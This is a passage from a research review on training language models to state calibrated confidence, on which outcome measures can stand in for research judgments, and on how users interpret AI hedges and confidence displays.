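RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and its discrimination carried over much better than the classifier's to the other datasets, which covered trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. MIT EECS reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which is consistent with the HotpotQA result. On the other datasets, it fell by a little over half.

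An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the average combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and its confidence was roughly 34 points too high. On common-sense questions, it was right 91% of the time and its confidence was roughly 30 points too low. The model seems to have carried over a moderate level of confidence from its training questions. It would therefore give users too few warnings on hard questions and too many on easy ones.

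The results on mathematics were similar but less one-sided. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, at the same accuracy. However, the classifier was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR caught up when the model was first trained on 500 analyses written by a stronger model. That version did badly outside mathematics, often finding the right answer but writing an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the instructions fixed most of the problem.

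Users can't get the same effect by asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to write the same analysis of its uncertainties, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR also worked on two other small models, although on Qwen3-8B the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar questions, the original model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. The student with two proposals could check for this by asking in separate conversations how likely each proposal is to be the better one. If the two probabilities add up to 150%, at least one is too high.

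### A cheaper method that leaves the answers alone

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared gap without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a program reads off the probability that the model would write each number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps for each number, weighted by those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "40" with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.62, and training shifts probability towards the lower number. The loss treats the answer as given, so training does not reward deliberately wrong answers.

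Training with ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions, with one answer each, and four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, it cut a Llama model's ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 and a Ministral model's from 0.68 to 0.10, but a Qwen model's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. Average AUROC over five question sets rose from 0.52–0.62 to 0.67–0.69. These figures are not comparable with RLCR's because the two groups set up HotpotQA differently and started from different model versions.

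After training to state their confidence only as percentages, the models could also sort their answers into high, medium and low confidence, with an average AUROC between 0.63 and 0.66. The Llama model could also express doubt in ordinary sentences, which separated right from wrong answers about as well as its percentages did. This is encouraging for research advice, where a phrase such as "I lean towards the second" is more natural than a number.

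Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to judge the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. Its confidence scores were more accurate than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 versus 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.63 versus 0.59. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) cites similar work in which models predicted whether other models' answers were correct at least as well as those models did themselves. Accurate confidence may therefore depend less on self-knowledge than on having seen which kinds of answer tend to be wrong.

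### Old habits of stating confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward or punish what a model does, and most models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

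Wang and colleagues show mathematically why this habit persists. Training pushes the model towards each confidence value with a strength equal to the probability of stating that value, multiplied by how much its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose the true chance of being correct is 30%, and the model says 90% in 99 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model used both numbers equally often. With 32 attempts per question, as in Damani and colleagues' training, the model would not say 30% even once on nearly three quarters of such questions.

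When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted among a few common confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final tests on eight mathematics sets, however, its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

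CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a correct attempt gets a target of 65% and an incorrect one gets 15%, so the average across all attempts is 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. It learns to imitate the reasoning of correct attempts only, but learns confidence from both correct and incorrect ones.

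| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Accuracy also rose slightly, and all four of the other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried improved too. But outside mathematics, the subject used for training, most of the gain was in calibration. AUROC rose by only two points, and CalibSFT by itself lowered it.

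One of those four methods, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), uses a penalty that is flawed in theory but did no visible harm in tests. It rewards answers and confidence separately. Its target for confidence is also a mixture of the success rate and the individual result, but it penalises the absolute gap between stated confidence and that target, not the squared gap. With equal weights, a model that is right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by stating 85%. Yet in Wang and colleagues' tests, the method's ECE was close to RLCR's, at 0.12 on mathematics and 0.32 elsewhere.

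### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, which may fail on new questions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) therefore have the model state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its confidence in its answer. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty that doesn't require anyone to grade the reasoning. The penalty is for any gap between the two confidence numbers if the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong.

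With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, this lowered ECE on other kinds of questions to 0.16, from 0.20 with RLCR, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. The model was less overconfident, but its confidence scores were no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

The reward may explain part of this, because its extra penalties favor understating confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. Understatement lowers the ECE of a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but it would raise the ECE on tasks where the model's confidence is already accurate or too low. The confidence of the stronger Qwen3-8B did become somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from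 0.66 to 0.69 elsewhere, so the stated confidence in the reasoning can be informative.

### What do models learn from this training?

All these methods work much better on questions similar to their training questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) give the best explanation so far in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to predict before answering and could not reason in writing, so the task was to recognize which questions they could answer.

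Yax and colleagues compared each prediction with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how strongly it concentrates on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Consistency is one minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answers to the highest possible entropy, so it runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is correct and 1% if it is not.

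Training appeared to work very well. Before it, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the researchers had held back. (The trained models gave their predictions through an added numerical readout instead of words, so the comparison is not quite like for like.)

On science and medicine, however, the predictions tracked how consistently the model answered more closely than how accurately it answered. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where its accuracy was far lower.

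In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-back questions were multiplications by a single digit, and the training questions included multiplications by larger numbers, so the test was close to what the model had practised. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency instead of accuracy.

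The order in which the models learned fits this explanation. Early in training, they learned to match their confidence to the consistency of their answers. On science and medicine, they later learned almost exactly how well they did on the individual training questions, but this knowledge did not extend to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare it to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. Consistency can be used for any question because it depends only on the model's own answers.

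They also checked whether the readout was merely copying consistency from the final layer, where the model's answer probabilities form. When they moved the readout to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency, but their close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

#### Consistent errors

Consistency is a reasonable guide to confidence because a competent model is usually right when it always gives the same answer. If it is right on 85 of 100 questions that it answers consistently, confidence based on consistency will be about 85% for all 100, including the 15 it gets wrong. A model can be as confident in something false from its training text as in something true, so it can't distinguish these errors from its correct answers. Yax and colleagues suggest that no amount of introspection may reveal them.

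An overall calibration score can also hide the problem. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* trained confidence on earlier versions of a model and tested it on later ones. On the full data, calibration could appear to have no room for improvement. On selected contrast sets, both self-consistency and confidence training on the earlier versions did worse than training on the later versions.

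Consistent errors are especially likely in research judgment, because a biased taste skews answers in the same direction every time. In the test of research proposals described earlier, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal fitted its question. Asking such a model ten times would mostly produce the same preference. Claude Fable 5's answers hardly depended on which proposal came first, yet it agreed with experienced researchers on only 60% of pairs. If a model based its stated confidence on how consistent its answers were, it would reassure the student even when its taste was consistently wrong.

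Written reasoning might help, since an analysis can reveal a mistake that repeated answers would not. Yax and colleagues did not test this, and their models were far weaker than current assistants. But RLCR models write such analyses, and their AUROC on unfamiliar questions was still only 0.68.

These methods also train a model to report only how likely its answer is to be correct. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the key, regardless of what the user would have answered alone. An RLCR model could truthfully tell the experienced statistician that it is 95% sure without improving the statistician's answer. In principle, a developer could use the same squared gap but set the outcome to 1 if the user decided better with the assistant than without it, and 0 otherwise. The model would then score best by reporting the probability that it will help, but every training example would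 need a record of what the user would have decided alone.

Training a model to give even the simpler message, "I am probably wrong", requires outside verdicts on its answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, points out that a model can't compute its own accuracy without ground truth. Yax and colleagues' models learned to track their accuracy on arithmetic from 108,000 questions with known answers. The test of research proposals has only 92 pairs, and a few researchers' opinions serve as the right answers.

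## What can confidence be trained on when there is no answer key?

Calibration training needs known outcomes, but for many research judgments the outcome arrives years later, depends partly on luck or remains in dispute. A developer therefore has to train on a substitute, and the choice of substitute determines what an assistant means when it tells the student that it is 70% confident in the second proposal.

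| What the developer trains on | What "70% confident" means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert votes | Seven in ten experienced researchers would prefer the second proposal | Experts can share a mistake |
| Publication | The second has a 70% chance of ending up in the more prestigious journal | Execution, writing and luck also affect where a paper appears |
| Citations | The second has a 70% chance of collecting more citations | People may notice good work late or not at all |
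| A later experiment | The second has a 70% chance of doing better on a measure fixed in advance | The result may not have been worth having |

These numbers could differ widely for the same proposal. A careful replication of a famous experiment might have a 90% chance of giving a clear answer but a 10% chance of appearing in a top journal.

The result of a later experiment comes closest to what the student wants to know, but it exists only for proposals that somebody carries out. If researchers run only what the assistant recommends, its training data will never include a good proposal that it rejected. Running inexpensive pilot studies of randomly chosen proposals would avoid this. The studies might also teach agents to judge their own proposals better. *rTaste*, which has AI agents propose inexpensive experiments, found that the agents were weaker at this.

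### Expert votes

Suppose seven of ten experts prefer the second proposal. A developer who trains on the majority vote records "second" as the right answer, and a squared penalty is then lowest when the assistant states 100% confidence in that answer. If the developer instead records the vote of one expert picked at random, the same penalty is lowest, on average, at 70%.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual tests can hide the overconfidence that majority labels cause. They simulated a task on which annotators agreed about some examples and split 70 to 30 on others, then calibrated a classifier against the majority labels. Calibration lowered the classifier's expected calibration error from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against individual annotators'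 labels.

Tao and colleagues also used real data, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model calibrated against the majority judgment had an ECE of 0.106 when measured against individual judgments. Calibrating it against one randomly chosen person's judgment per example cut this to 0.028, about as good as using all 100. So a developer who can afford 1,000 expert opinions could spread them over 1,000 proposals instead of asking ten experts about each of 100. The opinions have to be a fair sample, though. TASTE raised agreement among researchers through discussion and by keeping only strongly held preferences, and confidence trained on such clear cases would be too high on close ones.

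Training on single votes also has a drawback for the student. Experts split evenly on some pairs of proposals, while on others they would all agree but the assistant can't tell which proposal they would prefer. Training on single votes produces a confidence of 50% in both cases, because as far as the assistant can tell, a random expert is equally likely to prefer either proposal. Yet the student should respond differently, because asking an expert would settle the choice only if the experts agree. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs at least two votes on the same pair. Two random experts will agree half the time when opinion is evenly split, and always when it is unanimous. A model could learn to predict the chance of agreement as a second number.

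Without such training, a model's confidence may not reflect disagreement among people. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), five people rated the politeness of each of 498 requests. The confidence of six models correlated at most 0.14 with how far the five ratings differed. In the few statistically significant correlations, confidence was higher where people disagreed more. Rating politeness is very different from judging research, but a developer should not assume that an unsure model has detected disagreement among experts.

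Training on the full range of opinion may improve little on ordinary calibration. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared two otherwise similar models that rated the severity of cyberbullying, one of them trained on the annotators' disagreements. After both models were calibrated the same way, the one trained on disagreements had a Brier score only about 0.009 better.

Training on experts' preferences has a larger effect on accuracy for scientific judgments. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of items that the same scientist had rated for novelty, feasibility or probability. These models beat the 61% rate of agreement between people, while the best ready-made preference model scored between 49% and 55%. A preference model scores each item and converts the difference between two scores into a probability (a difference of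 0.85 corresponds to 70%). Here, training also pushed scores further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more, so the probabilities would need recalibrating before a user saw them.

### Where papers appeared

Expert votes are expensive, but journals leave a public record of what editors and reviewers accepted. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used that record to train models in eight fields, including psychology, economics and management. They sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the journal and the authors. The model being trained learned to name the tier from the pitch, without any written reasoning. Each field had between 2,094 and 5,593 training examples.

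The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same 120 pitches as the models.

| Management pitches | Placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models from March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
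| Best of the eleven models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The majority vote is based on about three experts per pitch and leaves out 31 pitches on which they tied. That doesn't explain the gap, because two trained models combined scored 62.9% on the remaining 89 pitches. But the models were trained on 4,479 examples of how Gong and colleagues' tiers worked, and the experts had seen none.

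Six of the eleven untrained models also never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. *SoundnessBench* (2026) shows similar leniency in an older open model, Llama 3.3, which flagged only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more critical prompt raised this to 56%, but it also lowered the share of sound proposals that the model recognised as sound from 100% to 74%.

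When Gong and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two management pitches instead, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. Because the untrained model could already rank pitches fairly well, much of what it learned in training must have been where one tier ends and the next begins. The student is comparing two proposals, so the relevant gain is about eight percentage points.

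#### How good is the confidence?

Gong and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the tier it named. For all three models in all eight fields, average confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The difference ranged from 7 percentage points in management to 24 in psychology. The experts' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.06).

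The calibration results depend heavily on the model. GPT-4.1-nano, which Gong and colleagues feature in their main results, had the lowest average ECE, 0.092. In management its ECE was 0.096, while Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model there, had an ECE of 0.358. Since Qwen3-4B was right 59.2% of the time, an error that large suggests its average confidence was around 95%. Recalibration could probably fix much of this, but neither model had both the 59.2% accuracy and the low calibration error. GPT-5.5, without special training, had an even higher average ECE of 0.626.

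The most confident 10% of predictions were right 94.6% of the time, averaged across fields and models. In management, however, that 10% is only 12 pitches. Two of the three models got all 12 right, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Of the next 12 pitches, the models got only six or seven right. An editor could still reasonably use such a model to decide which pitches to read first.

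Agreement between models is easy to misread in the same way. All four management models named the same tier for 14 of the 30 exceptional pitches, and they were right every time. A unanimous "exceptional" could still be wrong, because the four also agreed on 15 wrong answers for lower-tier pitches, and some of those may have been "exceptional".

#### Well calibrated about prestige

Suppose 70% of studies on a fashionable topic reach top journals, compared with 30% of those on an unfashionable one, but the ideas are equally often sound. A model that gives 70% confidence to each study on the first topic and 30% to each study on the second is perfectly calibrated for predicting publication in top journals, but its confidence is no better than chance at identifying which ideas are sound.

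A similar effect may explain the 85.5% accuracy in psychology, the highest of the eight fields. Psychology's lowest tier includes specialist journals on religion and on reproduction and infancy, while the journal for environmental psychology is in the second tier. A model could place a pitch about childbirth in the lowest tier from its topic alone. Three of the eight journals in the top two tiers mainly publish reviews, which are also easy to recognise.

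Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain the result, because untrained models would then have done better than chance. But an untrained model has no information about which topics belong to which tier in someone else's ranking, and it could learn this from a few thousand examples. A better test would compare pitches on the same topic from different tiers.

Their other checks give the method some support. When they shortened the management pitches to two or three sentences, GPT-4.1 kept most of its accuracy (49.2%, down from 55.0%), but GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 still reached 46.7% on the recent pitches, although it called too many of them exceptional. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other fields, so most of what they had learned did not carry over. An assistant with a good record in one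 field would therefore have to tell users that the record doesn't apply to other fields.

The pitches also differ from a student's proposal, because they come from finished articles. One example ends with the claim that the study reveals a "dark side" of family motivation, which gives away the finding. Every article in the data was published somewhere, so the data contain no ideas that failed completely.

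Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal tier does not measure objective merit. A strong idea may end up in a minor journal because of poor execution, and models trained on publication records may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They propose using the models to sort submissions for human reviewers, not to replace the reviewers. Even in that role, a confident rejection could do harm if the model is most confident about unfashionable topics.

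### Citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on how often researchers cited papers after publication. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The models read the title and abstract of each paper, reasoned in writing, and predicted which had more citations.

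The best trained model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the model scored 83.1%. It also predicted which of two submissions to a leading machine learning conference had better review scores, with 88.5% accuracy.

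Tong and colleagues ran the sort of test that the psychology result needs. Training still improved two models by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by topic and on others matched by author and institution. Topic and fame therefore can't explain the whole gain, although matching can't remove every such bias.

Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and were not available to reviewers when they judged the work. Avoiding the delay is a real advantage of journal tiers, and Tong and colleagues themselves note that some important papers attract few citations at first. The second objection is less persuasive, since journal tiers measure prestige directly.

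The training used the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which doesn't score confidence. The same labels would support a calibration reward, and 720,341 pairs would give a developer plenty of outcomes to train on. The resulting confidence would still apply only to pairs with a clear difference in citations, and a student's two proposals may be much closer than that.

A model's apparent ability can vary greatly with the developer's choice of stand-in for an answer key. GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper in 81.6% of Tong and colleagues' pairs without special training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, matched researchers' preferences on only 48% of the pairs in TASTE. The two tests used different materials as well as different labels, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the stand-in, but neither score would be a safe substitute for the other.

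### When several answers are reasonable

So far the assistant has had to pick one answer and give one confidence level for it. But if a student asks why a training run gave a surprisingly good result, there may be three plausible explanations, and the student would want to check more than one. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages a model from listing several explanations because it rewards the model for its single most likely answer.

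In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write several different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between each confidence and the outcome. Suppose the model lists three explanations, exactly one of which is right: a data error (40% likely), a lucky random seed (30%) or a real improvement (30%). Reporting those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.78, while reporting 100% for the data error and 0% for the others gives 0.60.

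On a medical data set where several diagnoses can be correct, lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. But the first choice on the lists was correct 43% of the time instead of 55%. The confidences on the lists were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 across all answers.

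Users can't get the same range of answers by asking an ordinary model the same question repeatedly. When Puri and colleagues drew 30 diagnoses per patient from a model trained to give single answers, it produced about four distinct diagnoses, compared with about eight from a model trained to write lists.

The method worked less well when Puri and colleagues removed necessary information from trivia questions. The right answer was on the list only 27% of the time, but the model tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, as if one of its answers had to be right. Its first choice had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give a single answer and a confidence. A student who gets three explanations with confidences that add up to 100% should ask how likely a different cause is.

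All of these tasks had known answers. For research advice, expert votes would suit this format, because the number beside each option could be the share of experts expected to choose it.

### What an assistant can honestly report today

An assistant can give a confidence number if it also names the outcome the number predicts. Nobody could check "I'm 70% sure the second proposal is better" without a measurable outcome to stand in for "better", such as the rank of the journal that publishes the study. Publication records may provide good support for "studies like this usually appear in mid-ranking journals", but they can't show that an idea is mediocre.

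An assistant needs evidence of a split, such as conflicting reviews or a published dispute, before it says "Experts split on this." Its own uncertainty is not enough. If it has only general evidence, it can truthfully say, "Experienced researchers often disagree about choices like this." TASTE supports this weaker statement for short AI safety proposals, but it doesn't show that experts disagree about any particular pair of proposals.

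An assistant can honestly say "My record on such questions is near chance" if a developer has recently measured that record on the same kind of question. The assistant should also say what the developer measured in place of correctness, such as agreement with experienced researchers.

The assistant may still have something useful to add. On the 89 management pitches with a clear expert majority, Gong and colleagues' two combined models were right on 32 that the experts got wrong, and wrong on 13 that the experts got right. A model with that record shouldn't tell an editor that it has nothing to add about where a paper might appear, even when its best guess is probably wrong. How much it would add is unknown, because the experts never saw its predictions.

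## Do users understand these signals and act on them?

An assistant with accurate confidence still has to communicate it to users. A student who reads "I lean towards the second proposal" has to work out how sure the assistant is, decide whether that confidence is justified, and act accordingly. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly with quiz questions and medical facts, which have known answers.

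### What "probably" means when a model writes it

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from most people but does so consistently, an attentive user could learn what it means. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, Liu and Cohan had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They defined the meaning of "I think" for each model and set of questions as the average confidence over all sentences containing that phrase.

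The meanings of the phrases were fairly stable within a set of questions but changed between sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value that Liu and Cohan calculated for a phrase differed from GPT-5's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on average when the new questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from another. The average values of different phrases were also similar, although the models' confidence in single sentences usually ranged from near 0 to near 1.

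Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this agreement came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With models like these, users learn more from whether the assistant hedged than from which hedge it used. A researcher who has learned over months of coding how often an assistant is right when it says "probably" can't assume it will be right as often when the question is about proposals.

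People and models also disagree about what the words mean. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 115 phrases that people had rated in earlier psychological research, averaging 336 ratings each. The ratings run from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite". Duan and colleagues scored the answers of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, by the human ratings of the phrases in them. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics.

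One problem was that models often wrote "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the word would be. A student who reads the word in the ordinary way would discount a good suggestion. Duan and colleagues propose using a record of right and wrong answers to learn a separate confidence value for each phrase and model. This would work for mathematics, but there are too few verdicts on research proposals to learn from.

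Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether users rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to be noise. A model that uses the two interchangeably would send users very different signals at the same level of confidence. The neutral phrase "I would answer it's" got 68%, so people seem to treat an unhedged answer as fairly confident.

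### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of hedging by language models, an experiment with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. For two of those groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

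| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Final answers that were right | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

(The group without AI never saw its answers, so 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer by themselves.)

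Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. The two hedging groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the study does not show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear." When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop.

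The hedges also appeared on answers at random, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from people learning which answers to distrust. In the first-person group, people were right about as often when the answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). Seeing some hedges apparently made them more careful with all of the AI's answers, which helped because half of those answers were wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably make people less accurate.

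Even with first-person hedges, people did only about as well as those who had no AI, 93% of whom searched the internet. The most useful message for users of this system would have been "you would do better without me". None of the groups saw that message, and the other experiments on wording tested only versions of "I am probably wrong".

Microsoft has since turned the result into design guidance for developers, with "I'm not sure, but it seems..." and "I am 60% confident that..." as examples. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with a system's actual users. For a research assistant, those users would be researchers with real decisions to make.

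### Longer reasons, percentages and shaded words

Research advice usually comes with reasons, which also affect readers' confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the experiment mainly measures how readers judge answers.

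The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The explanations left out most of the information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones: AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of confidence alone. The long explanations were only about 100 words, and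 an assistant can easily write a whole page in favour of the second proposal. The student will probably be more confident after reading it, whether or not the choice is good.

A percentage is harder to misread than "probably", though Kim and colleagues cite research in which even experts often misinterpreted numbers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of presenting numerical uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with the help of an AI that was right on half of them. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty at all. The others saw one of these:

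- a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- the answer with each word shaded according to how uncertain the model had been when writing it

The single percentage did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or checked its answer, but it made them slightly less sure of their own answers (4.09 versus 4.25 on a five-point scale).

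People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less. They clicked on its links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Their accuracy was about the same (64.6% compared with 65.7%), but they didn't finish any sooner, so the benefit to them is unclear.

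Shading had the opposite of its intended effect. Agreement with the AI rose from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have assumed that the unshaded words had been confirmed.

None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy. The shading came from the model's word probabilities and the percentages from its own estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Better numbers might have made any of the displays more useful.

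### Heeding a warning without benefiting from it

Users heed a warning when they act differently because of it, but they benefit only if the new decision is better. Steyvers and colleagues found a clear case of people heeding warnings without benefiting. They simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the trials where the two happened to match. On these trials, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate than before.

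Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but most knew too little about the subject to choose a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could often find a better answer by searching the web, and they searched more after a first-person hedge (34% compared with 23%). A student choosing between two proposals can't look up which one is better. The same hedge might help if the student can ask an experienced colleague or has time for a pilot study. Otherwise, it may only make the decision less comfortable.

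These results are weak evidence about research tasks, because the participants were mostly not experts, the questions had definite answers, and each one took a couple of minutes. Researchers know more than these participants did and could make better use of a warning. But they may never find out whether the warnings were accurate, so they have less chance to learn when to take them seriously. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

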